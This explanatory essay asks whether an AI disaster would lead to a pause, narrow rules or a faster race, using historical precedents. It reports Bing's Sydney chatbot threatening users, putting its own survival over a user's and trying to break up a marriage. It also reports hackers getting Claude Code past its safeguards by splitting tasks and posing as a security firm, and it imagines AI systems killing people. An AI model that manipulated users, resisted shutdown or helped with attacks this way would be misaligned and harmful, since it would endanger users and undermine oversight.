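# Would an AI catastrophe produce a pause or a faster race?

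## What could an AI disaster lead to, and what have other disasters led to?

By December 2026 no AI system had caused a catastrophe, in the sense of mass deaths or damage on a national scale. Smaller AI incidents, in which a system does harm, nearly does harm or visibly acts against its operators' intentions, had become common. Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to restrain frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) only after a disaster. Others doubt they would do so even then. With no AI catastrophe to study, both camps argue from the effects of other disasters, such as reactor accidents, the hole in the ozone layer, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and COVID-19.

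The argument is mostly about four outcomes. A pause is a deliberate stop to the development of more capable frontier AI, by one company or by all. Narrow regulation means rules aimed at the kind of harm that occurred, which leave the overall speed of development alone. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue by the AI research group AI Impacts, includes a clear example from the oil industry. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 10 million gallons of crude off Alaska in 1989, Congress phased in a requirement that tankers have double hulls. Securitization means treating an issue as a threat to national survival, which justifies exceptional measures by the state. Finally, a disaster might speed up the race, in which companies or states develop AI faster than they would choose to if their rivals slowed down. That could happen if people were impressed mainly by the technology's power,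 as Americans were by the launch of Sputnik.

An AI disaster could lead to a pause for some developers and a faster race for others. A government that came to see AI as a matter of survival might forbid private companies to train larger models while spending heavily on its own military programme.

Writers on AI risk often call such an event a warning shot, a term they use in two senses. Under the strict definition that AI Impacts quotes, a warning shot is a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) by making people more worried about later catastrophes. In the broader sense, it is any event short of irrecoverable disaster that raises concern about worse to come, which can include an alarming laboratory result that harms nobody. The strict definition excludes a disaster that sped up the race and made the world more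 dangerous, however many people it killed. The broader sense is more useful here because it leaves open what the event leads to.

Concern alone does not produce a law. The political scientist John Kingdon described policy change as depending on three streams. In the problem stream, an event or a statistic makes an issue impossible to ignore. In the policy stream, experts have already worked out a proposal that looks feasible and affordable. In the politics stream, the public mood, a new government or the line-up of interest groups favours action. When the three coincide, they open a policy window, a short period in which large change is possible, and somebody has to be ready to push a proposal through before it closes. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened such a window without a disaster. Within about a year, EU legislators had reworked their draft AI Act to cover models of this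 kind and Britain had set up an AI safety institute, though the international summit at Bletchley Park ended in a non-binding declaration.

A disaster acts mostly on the problem stream. Whether the other two would follow is roughly what people were arguing about in 2022.

### Three Mile Island or COVID?

The argument took place largely on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk. A common view there, which the writer David Chapman among others seemed to endorse, was that COVID had killed millions of people without making governments any keener to prevent pandemics, so an AI disaster would teach them nothing either. The pseudonymous writer lc replied in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022) that the right precedent was not COVID but the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Nuclear scientists had told activists for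 years that a meltdown was impossible. After it happened, the activists got regulation so heavy that new American plants stopped making economic sense, even though nobody could show that the accident had killed anyone.

lc thought the two cases differed in who could be blamed. A pandemic is a natural event, so only dull institutional failures are left to blame, whereas a reactor accident can be blamed on an industry. If journalists could blame a big technology company for millions of deaths, lc expected AI research to nearly shut down, and perhaps much of venture capital too. In lc's scenario, a large company sells an AI agent that is middling at war games but no good at creative research. Customers install it in infrastructure and military equipment, and groups of these agents attack people in public. Politicians then compete to condemn the company, which closes at least its AI research,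 and Congress creates an oversight body like the FDA.

lc did not expect the response to be wise. It would resemble what followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, with a new airport-screening agency and a war in the wrong country, but also a Department of Homeland Security and far larger budgets for the intelligence agencies. This comparison sits awkwardly beside the one with Three Mile Island. After 1979 the United States more or less stopped ordering reactors. After 2001 the American state grew, and took on powers it had not had before. If AI went the way of counter-terrorism, the result would be securitization, and research might well continue under new management.

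Commenters found other gaps. One pointed out that the strongest pressure against nuclear technology had targeted weapons, yet the weapons programmes had mostly escaped regulation. By analogy, a disaster might end with the public banned from buying powerful chips while the big laboratories carried on. Another noted that restricting reactors in the United States is enough to prevent meltdowns there, but restricting AI in one country does not stop people from training it elsewhere. Research might move abroad or continue under another name. Pressed on this, lc claimed only that regulation would delay things "a little". lc also thought the scenario unlikely, because a misaligned AI with enough influence to kill millions would probably be able to kill everyone.

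Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, was more pessimistic. In early 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy first, as a practice run. The test was whether governments would restrict gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, for instance more transmissible, usually to anticipate how they might evolve. Restricting it looked easy because public agencies often funded it and its defenders were, as Soares described them, a handful of researchers who found it cool. The pandemic had also killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Yet by 2022 there was nothing close to a global ban, and American agencies were still funding the work. With AI, the financial interest in continuing is enormous and the case for expecting catastrophe is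 more abstract. If governments could not manage the easier problem after a disaster, Soares saw little reason to expect them to manage AI.

lc replied that COVID had no clear culprit, and added that American gain-of-function laboratories had escaped consequences because COVID had not come from them. Others objected that COVID is a single case. Governments acted after 11 September, and they acted on the year-2000 computer bug, loose Soviet nuclear material and asteroid tracking before any disaster happened. A defender of Soares answered that nobody was claiming governments always fail. The claim was that controlling advanced AI would require governments to do better than they had ever done at anything, and that they had done worse than usual in the test most like AI.

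That answer shows that lc and Soares were addressing different questions. lc was predicting that governments would do something drastic, while Soares was predicting that they would not do something adequate. Both would be right if governments cracked down crudely on American companies but development continued in secret or in other countries.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied to lc along these lines. He defined a warning shot as an event in which people perceive AI to have caused a very large amount of destruction. He thought it entirely plausible that such an event would lengthen the time left before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board), and just as plausible that it would shorten it. He was more confident that it would not turn a civilisation that was failing badly into one that was coping. If a disaster ever seemed to do that, he thought,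 things must already have been close to going well. The most useful disaster he could imagine was an accident with a narrow AI system two to four decades before general AI, which might delay general AI by five years, but he did not expect that to happen.

### What became of gain-of-function research

Soares's test has since had a different result. As late as December 2023, AI Impacts reported that the theory that COVID came from a laboratory had led to some attempts at a ban but no significant change in policy. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, lists a first implementing notice on 7 May 2025 and a second, on terminating or suspending dangerous gain-of-function projects, on 18 June. The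 agencies suspended 40 of these projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a Chinese-language report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). All 40 were still on hold in September 2026.

A lasting policy took another year. The White House science office approved it on 20 July 2026 to replace oversight rules from 2024, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Risky proposals used to get extra scrutiny, but the government now refuses outright to fund seven kinds of experiment. These include experiments that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system, the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus, and work on "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal grants and be barred from new ones for up to five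 years.

The policy covers only federally funded work. It is planned to take effect in mid-November 2026, and a working group will consider what to do about private laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from a University of Minnesota centre on infectious disease. New controls on those laboratories would require action by Congress. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of such research, warned that the policy might be too lax or too strict, according to the article that 虎嗅网 republished.

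The laboratory-leak theory helped bring about these restrictions. People had feared for decades that an altered pathogen might escape from a laboratory, and the pandemic heightened that fear because some believed scientists had engineered the virus. Others thought the evidence pointed to wild or farmed animals, and the dispute was still unresolved when the restrictions came. The change of government in January 2025 explains the timing better than any new finding about the virus. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had been visible since 2020, but the politics changed five years later.

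This weakens both sides of the 2022 argument. Soares could no longer say that governments had done approximately nothing. lc's explanation for the inaction is also weaker, because the American laboratories eventually faced consequences without anyone having to prove that they were to blame. Suspicion was enough for a new government that wanted to act. Soares's point about coordination still holds, since one country has withdrawn its own money but a global ban is no nearer. The five-year delay also matters, because it is longer than the time from the release of ChatGPT to the end of 2026.

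### Reactors and the ozone layer

The Three Mile Island accident, on which lc put much weight, began on 28 March 1979, when a cooling failure partly melted the core of a reactor in Pennsylvania. Faulty equipment and operators' mistakes made the failure worse. The harm from the radiation was too small to measure, but around 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident and a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had come out twelve days before the accident. A presidential commission investigated, the federal government then tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspectorate. Companies cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and the regulator approved no new ones until 2012.

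So far this fits lc's account. But the federal regulator had existed since 1975, safety rules were already getting stricter, and AI Impacts notes that utilities had cancelled many planned plants before the accident. Because the nuclear industry was already losing orders, Three Mile Island is weaker evidence for what would happen to an industry that investors are rushing into.

The Three Mile Island accident changed little abroad. Several governments sent observers or reviewed their own plants, and in 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear matters, began offering safety reviews to states that asked for them, but nobody negotiated a treaty. The radiation had stayed in Pennsylvania, and American regulators could fix the failures alone.

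The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout before Moscow had admitted to anything. About 30 people died within three months. The World Health Organization estimated around 9,000 later cancer deaths, but that figure is disputed. Within five months, governments had agreed two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires states to give early notice of a nuclear accident, and the other covers helping each other after one. The IAEA was much of the reason they agreed so quickly, because it had experts whom both Cold War blocs trusted and lawyers who could draft the conventions, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

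The conventions deal with warning and assistance and do not limit how many reactors a country may build or run, although people often cite them as proof that disasters produce international restraint. The restraint after Chernobyl came from individual states. A 1987 referendum led Italy to close all its nuclear plants, and the Soviet Union slowed its building programme.

International and national responses also differed after Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling of a Japanese nuclear plant in March 2011. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl, but the international response was a non-binding action plan. Japan shut down all its reactors, one of the most complete national pauses on record, and later restarted only some of them. Germany decided to give up nuclear power permanently. Counting only treaties would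 therefore understate Fukushima's effect as a warning.

Only the ozone case ended in a worldwide agreement to phase out a technology, and a measurement triggered it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers fought off regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which has since phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

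By then, the UN's environment programme had laid the institutional groundwork, and the draft treaty included trade sanctions. A fund for poorer countries followed. DuPont, the largest producer, had developed profitable substitutes and come to support controls, which made it easier for the Reagan administration, which generally opposed regulation, to back a strong text. All three of Kingdon's streams (problem, policy and politics) were in place. Frontier AI has no obvious counterpart to DuPont's substitutes, because a company that gave up building more capable models would have nothing equivalent to sell.

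### Five conditions, and how much they can bear

Set side by side, these cases suggest five conditions under which a shock leads to an international agreement:

- an institution already exists that has technical expertise and can convene the states concerned;
- the cause is unambiguous;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the main powers have political reasons to cooperate;
- a workable remedy is at hand.

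Chernobyl and the ozone hole roughly met all five conditions. Three Mile Island did no harm abroad. An AI catastrophe might well cross borders, but it could be unclear whether the cause was the model, the company that deployed it, or someone who misused it, and the United States and China are rivals in AI. No AI agency has standing close to what the IAEA had in 1986.

This seems sensible as a checklist for negotiators but is weak as a finding. There are as many conditions as well-studied cases, and people picked the cases because they are famous and well documented, so disasters that led to nothing and were forgotten are missing. The conditions also overlap, and "political reasons to cooperate" comes close to restating the result, since the best evidence that governments had such reasons is that they cooperated.

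Some cases fit this pattern badly. Fukushima had a trusted agency and an obvious cause but produced no new treaty, perhaps because the 1986 conventions already covered nuclear accidents. COVID had a disputed origin and came amid rivalry between the United States and China, yet governments adopted a binding pandemic agreement in 2025. It took more than three years to negotiate, provides no power of direct enforcement, and does not include the United States. Mad cow disease, the oddest precedent on AI Impacts' list, suggests that a disaster can hurt a technology that did not cause it. The disease had almost nothing to do with genetically modified crops, but in the years after it reached humans in 1995, opposition to such crops rose by double digits in many European countries and led to a de facto EU moratorium. Cloning also contributed to that opposition.

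Clear attribution, then, is neither necessary for restraint nor enough to guarantee it, though it probably affects how fast restraint comes. The most specific forecast from the 2022 debate depends on it entirely. In the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (5 June 2022), an essay on why advanced AI would probably kill everyone, a commenter imagined a catastrophe with at least a million immediate, graphic deaths in or near the developed world. The commenter gave a more than 75 per cent chance that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would then stop for at least a month, and a more than 50 per cent chance that it would stop for at least a year. The commenter was guessing and claimed no special knowledge, and the other person in the exchange expected the laboratories not to stop even for a month.

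When the two discussed a $20 bet, the hard part was deciding what would count as clear attribution. The commenter suggested a public statement from the leader of each country with a major laboratory, including the United States and China, that an unaligned AI had caused the deaths. A panel of 200 experts would not be enough because, the commenter conceded, Facebook or China could simply ignore it. The commenter gave gain-of-function research after COVID as the example.

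## Why did Sydney change so little, and do AI crises become normal?

Eight months after that exchange about a bet, an AI system threatened members of the public, and nobody disputed that it was an AI. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, built on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Within days the first testers were posting conversations in which it turned hostile. It sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. It compared the technology reporter Matt O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH (2023), a public broadcaster in Boston. After Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, published the chatbot's confidential instructions, it called him a threat and wrote that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

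The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist who had just written that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He took that back in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). Over two hours, the chatbot had declared its love for him and tried to talk him out of his marriage. The experience left him "even frightened", as Mollman (2023) quoted him in Fortune.

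Microsoft treated all this as a product fault. In its review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, the company blamed sessions of 15 or more questions, which it said could confuse the model or let users provoke it. It added that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which it had not fully foreseen. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn.

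Users wanted their long conversations back, and Microsoft promised to restore them. Four days after imposing the cap, Microsoft allowed 6 turns per conversation and 60 a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. By 25 March the limits were 20 and 200, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model. Microsoft then confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4 all along, as GeekWire reported. OpenAI had therefore released a later version of the model behind Sydney to paying customers a month after Roose's column. In 2016, Microsoft had taken another chatbot, Tay, offline within a day of its launch because users had coaxed it into posting racist abuse. With Sydney, it only shortened conversations for a few weeks.

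### The pause letter and what came after it

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, issued an open letter dated eight days after the release of GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Elon Musk.

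No pause followed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not then training GPT-5, but he complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the month he signed the letter.

Governments did act in other ways. Besides the European and British measures already described, seven American companies promised the White House in July 2023 to let outsiders test their models before release. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These measures dealt with testing and disclosure, and none limited the pace of development.

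ChatGPT, Sydney and the letter all arrived within four months, so nobody can separate their effects cleanly. ChatGPT's popularity looks like the best explanation for what followed. By one common estimate, it had 100 million users after two months. Little in the new rules concerned chatbots turning on their users in long conversations, the behavior that had made Sydney notorious.

The letter probably mattered more than Sydney because it made the subject respectable, though that wasn't the effect its signatories wanted. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who questioned forecasters that April and May, provides a little direct evidence of the change in mood. Six of the participants most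 worried about AI lowered their estimates of the danger during the project, and three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4.

### A conclusion, not an observation

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, concluded from the reaction to Sydney that there would be no warning shots. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern uses the term only for events that do no harm, since a harmful one would be a disaster. But anybody can call a harmless event a minor bug, and an engineer will soon patch it. People who promise to take a risk seriously once they see a warning shot have therefore promised very little, because they decide for themselves what counts as one.

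Early failures will also look inept. Gwern compares them to a small child who coldly threatens to kill someone. Adults laugh because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody knows that AI models will turn out well. People found Sydney's threats funny because it could not carry them out. By August 2024 people had set its lines to music, users were getting newer models to adopt similar personas, and the investor Marc Andreessen was posting "FREE SYDNEY".

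*How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) offers a credible version of the view that Sydney's behaviour was a minor bug. Published on the blog of the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, it explains Roose's conversation as a kind of improvised theatre, with the chatbot playing along. This may well be right about the mechanism, but it is less reassuring about later systems that can send emails and run code, because a model could use those abilities to act out its part.

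Three Mile Island frightened Americans without measurably harming anyone, so Gwern's argument goes too far if it means that a harmless event can never alarm people. People can also decide beforehand how to interpret an event, by agreeing what they will do if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. Several AI companies later wrote such commitments into their safety policies, but none had done so by February 2023.

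Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that an event alarms only people who already understand what it would mean. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it has calculated that this would reduce costs and suffering. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut, another would blame a bad software update, and a bereaved family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the cause, most people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and some would be debating whether those patients should have been on life support at all.

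Her positive example is her own reaction to ChatGPT. She knew the linguists' arguments that a machine would need built-in rules of grammar to talk like a person, and that nobody had given ChatGPT any. When it talked anyway, she concluded that there were far fewer obstacles to dangerous AI than she had thought. Within months she had left her job to campaign, while millions of other people used the same program for tasks such as writing cover letters.

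This is one person's story, and Elmore has an interest in concluding that campaigning matters. But it agrees with *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what prominent guests said about AI on a popular podcast. The paper traces their disagreements mainly to different forecasts and beliefs about causes, and much less to different values. If so, people will fit a new incident into whatever account of AI they already hold.

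### Would 100,000 deaths change a sceptic's mind?

People often cite one statistic in support of this pessimism. In the version that circulates on LessWrong, researchers asked AI sceptics to suppose that AI incidents had killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion of damage, and the sceptics raised their estimate of extinction risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent.

The figures come from Rosenberg and colleagues' study, but the version on LessWrong conflates two questions. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and 11 people worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the participants debated each other and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They also gave the estimates they would hold if various events happened by 2030.

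The 0.25 per cent was the sceptics' median answer to a question about a smaller disaster, in which an AI system killed more than 10,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage within three days. The question with 100,000 deaths described an escalation, in which a first event killed at least 10,000 people or did $1 billion of damage, and a second event within three years killed at least 100,000 or did $10 billion. The sceptics' median answer to that question was 0.32 per cent when they spent about ten minutes on it and 1.3 per cent when they spent about an hour.

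So the sceptics did respond to the disasters in the careful version, moving about thirteenfold. More time had a similar effect when they were asked whether models could copy themselves and evade shutdown. Given a positive finding, their forecast was 0.25 per cent in the quick version and 1 per cent in the longer one. The worried group went the other way on the escalating disasters. Their quick median was 37 per cent, but in the longer forecasts it was 17 per cent if the disasters happened and about 23 per cent if they did not. Perhaps some of them expected a disaster to prompt a response that made the world safer, though with 11 people in a group, the difference could also be noise.

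Even the low figures are weak evidence about policy, because they measure belief in an existential catastrophe. A person can think extinction very unlikely and still want strict rules for a technology that has just killed 10,000 people. One sceptic in the study thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. The forecasts about a pause are more relevant. The median sceptic gave a 3 per cent chance that countries would enforce an international halt of at least six months by 2030, and the median worried participant gave 5 per cent. They made these forecasts while the open letter was in the news.

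### Eight criteria for a warning shot

A 2026 LessWrong framework separates what Gwern and Elmore discuss together. Its writers want an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI, and it counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action against superintelligence, which is a high bar. The framework lists eight criteria, which the table applies to Sydney.

| Criterion | What it requires | Sydney |
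|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Met: it happened |
| Timely | There is still time to prevent the worst | Met: the model was far too weak to cause a catastrophe |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Partly: the transcripts were disturbing, but nobody was hurt |
| Sudden | People experience a single moment | Met: ten days separated the launch from the cap |
| Unexpected | It upsets what people believed | Partly: it surprised Microsoft, but films had shown menacing computers for decades |
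| Attributed to AI | People blame AI | Partly: everyone knew that an AI wrote the words, but many blamed long chats or goading users |
| Producing backlash | People turn against further development | Not met: users asked for longer chats |
| Response available | A worked-out policy has advocates ready | Mostly not: the pause proposal came five weeks later, with no means of enforcing it |

Sydney did worst on the last two criteria, which are also the closest to the outcome the framework is meant to predict, so saying that it produced no restraint because it produced no backlash explains little. The case is more useful as evidence that an event can be sudden, public and plainly the work of an AI and still leave people wanting more of the product.

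The writers see the same difficulty in much larger disasters. A pandemic that someone started with an AI system's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but few people might learn of the AI's role. Its origin might stay in dispute, as COVID's has, and an engineered virus need not carry any trace of the software that helped design it. An AI company might find the incriminating conversations in its records, but it may have kept them only if its filters had flagged them as dangerous, in which case the filters would probably have blocked the help. Backlash is also doubtful because doctors and governments would be using AI to fight the disease.

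Investigators would have a better chance of showing that AI was involved in an attack on infrastructure, because automated attacks leave signs such as inhuman speed. But even a worse attack than past ones might not surprise the public, because hackers have attacked infrastructure before. In 2015 they cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 ransom attack on Colonial Pipeline damaged no equipment, but it caused petrol queues in the American south-east and got the White House involved. If a hostile state was behind an AI attack, the public would probably be angry with that state rather than with the technology.

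### Does normalization fit?

If each incident is a little worse than the last and none is a disaster, people may come to accept a level of danger they would once have refused. The classic account of this process is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, about the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to reach them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the joint still had a margin of safety, and certified the risk as acceptable. More damage followed on later flights, and each time the engineers compared it with damage they had already accepted. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised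 against flying in such cold weather. They could not prove their case with the data they had, and managers overruled them. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed procedure, under pressure from schedules and budgets, and that following it had led them step by step to the disaster. She called this process the normalization of deviance.

Microsoft's handling of Sydney looks similar in places. The company raised its limits in small steps, and when it allowed 10 turns per conversation on 8 March, a Microsoft executive wrote that steady engineering progress was "giving us confidence to expand the testing", as Digital Trends (2023) reported. But NASA's engineers deviated from a written design standard, while in 2023 nobody had written down how hostile a chatbot could be before its maker had to withdraw it. Microsoft also changed the product between steps, whereas NASA kept flying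 much the same joint. And a run without disasters is sometimes good evidence that a product is safe. To show normalization in Vaughan's sense, one would need to find a company that relaxed its own limits without learning anything new about what caused the failures.

Gwern uses Vaughan's phrase more loosely, for how the public got used to Sydney and began to enjoy it. That description fits well, but the reaction was closer to boredom than to Vaughan's process, and people can get over boredom quickly.

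People who have come to accept small incidents may still react strongly to a catastrophe. NASA accepted damaged seals for years, then grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger and redesigned the joint. If AI followed that pattern, little would change until the first large incident, which might lead to major changes, at least to the system that had failed.

### When chatbots were linked to deaths

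Harm to identifiable people has already drawn a different response than Sydney did. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service offering AI companions. His mother sued the company that October, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. Other families also sued, including the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a companion service.

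The companies changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Operators must have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and every three hours they must remind minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Families can sue if a breach harms them. On the same day, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. New York also brought in a law that autumn.

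This is a clear example of narrow regulation. The California law came about 20 months after Setzer's death, much sooner than the gain-of-function restrictions came, and it did not slow the training of more capable models. OpenAI and its competitors released several during the lawsuits.

The families had evidence that Elmore's imaginary hospitals lacked, because the conversations survived and a court could read them. Parents and legislators readily understood this evidence, because they had spent a decade worrying about what social media did to teenagers, and this was a worse form of the same worry. The remedies also came from the debate over social media, and included age limits, warnings and the right to sue. Hardly anyone in that debate had proposed that technology companies stop making their products more powerful.

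## Why might a disaster speed up the race?

The lawsuits over chatbots did not slow AI development, and a larger disaster might speed it up. People could decide that only better AI will protect them, that a rival country must not get ahead, or that AI matters too much to national survival to leave it to companies.

### Better AI as the remedy

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Hackers had directed it to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few. They got round its safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and telling the agent it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of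 the work, and people stepped in for only a handful of decisions.

The company then asked why it should go on developing and releasing such models. It answered that the abilities that help attackers also make Claude crucial to defenders, and that its own investigators had relied on Claude to analyse the evidence. This argument is somewhat persuasive in computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. But it better supports giving defenders early access to existing models than training more capable ones, which will help attackers too once they get hold of them. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the argument, because it sells Claude.

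Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect to hear the same argument after a much worse disaster. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their 2025 book, they imagine a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen that kills much of the population. The AI companies respond that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, so they must rush to build better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies say it was too stupid to notice and propose building a smarter one. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this may be too cynical.

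They also doubt that AI companies can learn from failure as other engineers do. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and changed the design. They argue that AI developers cannot trace a model's misbehaviour this way, and instead retrain the model until the misbehaviour becomes rare. This objection is weaker in the espionage case, because Anthropic could explain how the hackers had fooled Claude. It would be much stronger if a model had caused a disaster unprompted and its maker offered a more capable successor as the fix.

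### A rival to overtake

Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. Harm that people blame on a rival can give them a reason to overtake it. The usual precedent is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957.

Sputnik could do little except beep, but the rocket that launched it could carry a nuclear warhead to North America. President Eisenhower said publicly that the satellite did not worry him. Secret flights over the Soviet Union had shown him that the United States was ahead in nuclear capability, but he could not say so. NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone* recounts that his calm looked like weakness beside the alarm in Congress. The chairman of the Senate's Armed Services Committee announced that the Russians had "the ultimate weapon".

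Congress began hearings on a space plan that November, according to NASA's *65 Years Ago*. By the following October the United States had a new military research agency (now DARPA), a law to train more scientists and engineers, and a working NASA, according to Space.com's *Sputnik Moments*. The National Science Foundation's budget for 1959 was $134 million, almost $100 million more than the year before. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on closing a "missile gap" and promised 1,000 new missiles, far more than the Soviets had. The alarm of politicians and journalists was enough to start a race, even though the political analyst Samuel Lubell, who studied public opinion at the time, found no panic among ordinary Americans.

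*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Sputnik as its main example of a shock that makes institutions take a threat seriously, but concedes that they responded by racing. An AI shock could just as easily help people who want to develop AI faster.

Sputnik is an imperfect comparison for an AI disaster because it was a rival's success and hurt nobody. After Chernobyl, which was a rival's failure, Western governments negotiated conventions with the Soviet Union. The reaction to an AI disaster might therefore depend heavily on whether it looked like an attack or an accident. If Chinese hackers used AI to black out American cities, Americans would probably react as they did to Sputnik. If a Chinese company lost control of its own model, the case would be closer to Chernobyl, though some people would surely argue that only an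 American lead could keep such systems in safe hands.

### A matter of national survival

The idea of securitization comes from the Copenhagen School of international relations. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in a 1998 book, treating security as a status that people give to an issue, whatever the objective danger. As *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) explains, a politician or official makes a "securitizing move" by presenting something as a threat to the existence of a nation, a regime or a set of values. The move works if the audience accepts it. In 2001, road accidents killed about 42,000 Americans and the attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people, but only the attacks were treated as a threat to national survival.

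*High vs. Low AGI* predicts that such moves will be harder to make with commercial AI, because people who use a product every day can weigh abstract warnings against their own experience. They have no such experience of a secret military system. Security officials would also probably be more alarmed by an AI that can design a weapon or break into a power grid than by one that tries to copy itself, even if the copying is the better sign of a coming loss of control. A disaster involving such a weapon or attack would therefore make AI look to them like something their own side should have.

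Treating AI as a security issue can lead to more regulation or less. Chinese officials see threats from AI as threats to social stability and national development, and respond with comprehensive, state-centred regulation, according to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares China with the United States and the EU. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American politicians who equate leadership in AI with national security create an almost irresistible case against regulating it. It cites Vice President Vance's 2025 speech in Paris, in which he warned of adversaries weaponizing AI, and Amazon's submission to the government, which said that open markets served national security.

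The United States restricted nuclear technology at home while racing other countries to develop it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred American companies from owning reactors or bomb material and made much nuclear research secret, but the government kept building bombs. If a government restricted companies' AI work after a disaster and continued its own in secret, consumers might call it a pause because they would see fewer releases. A rival government would treat it as a military programme and start or enlarge its own.

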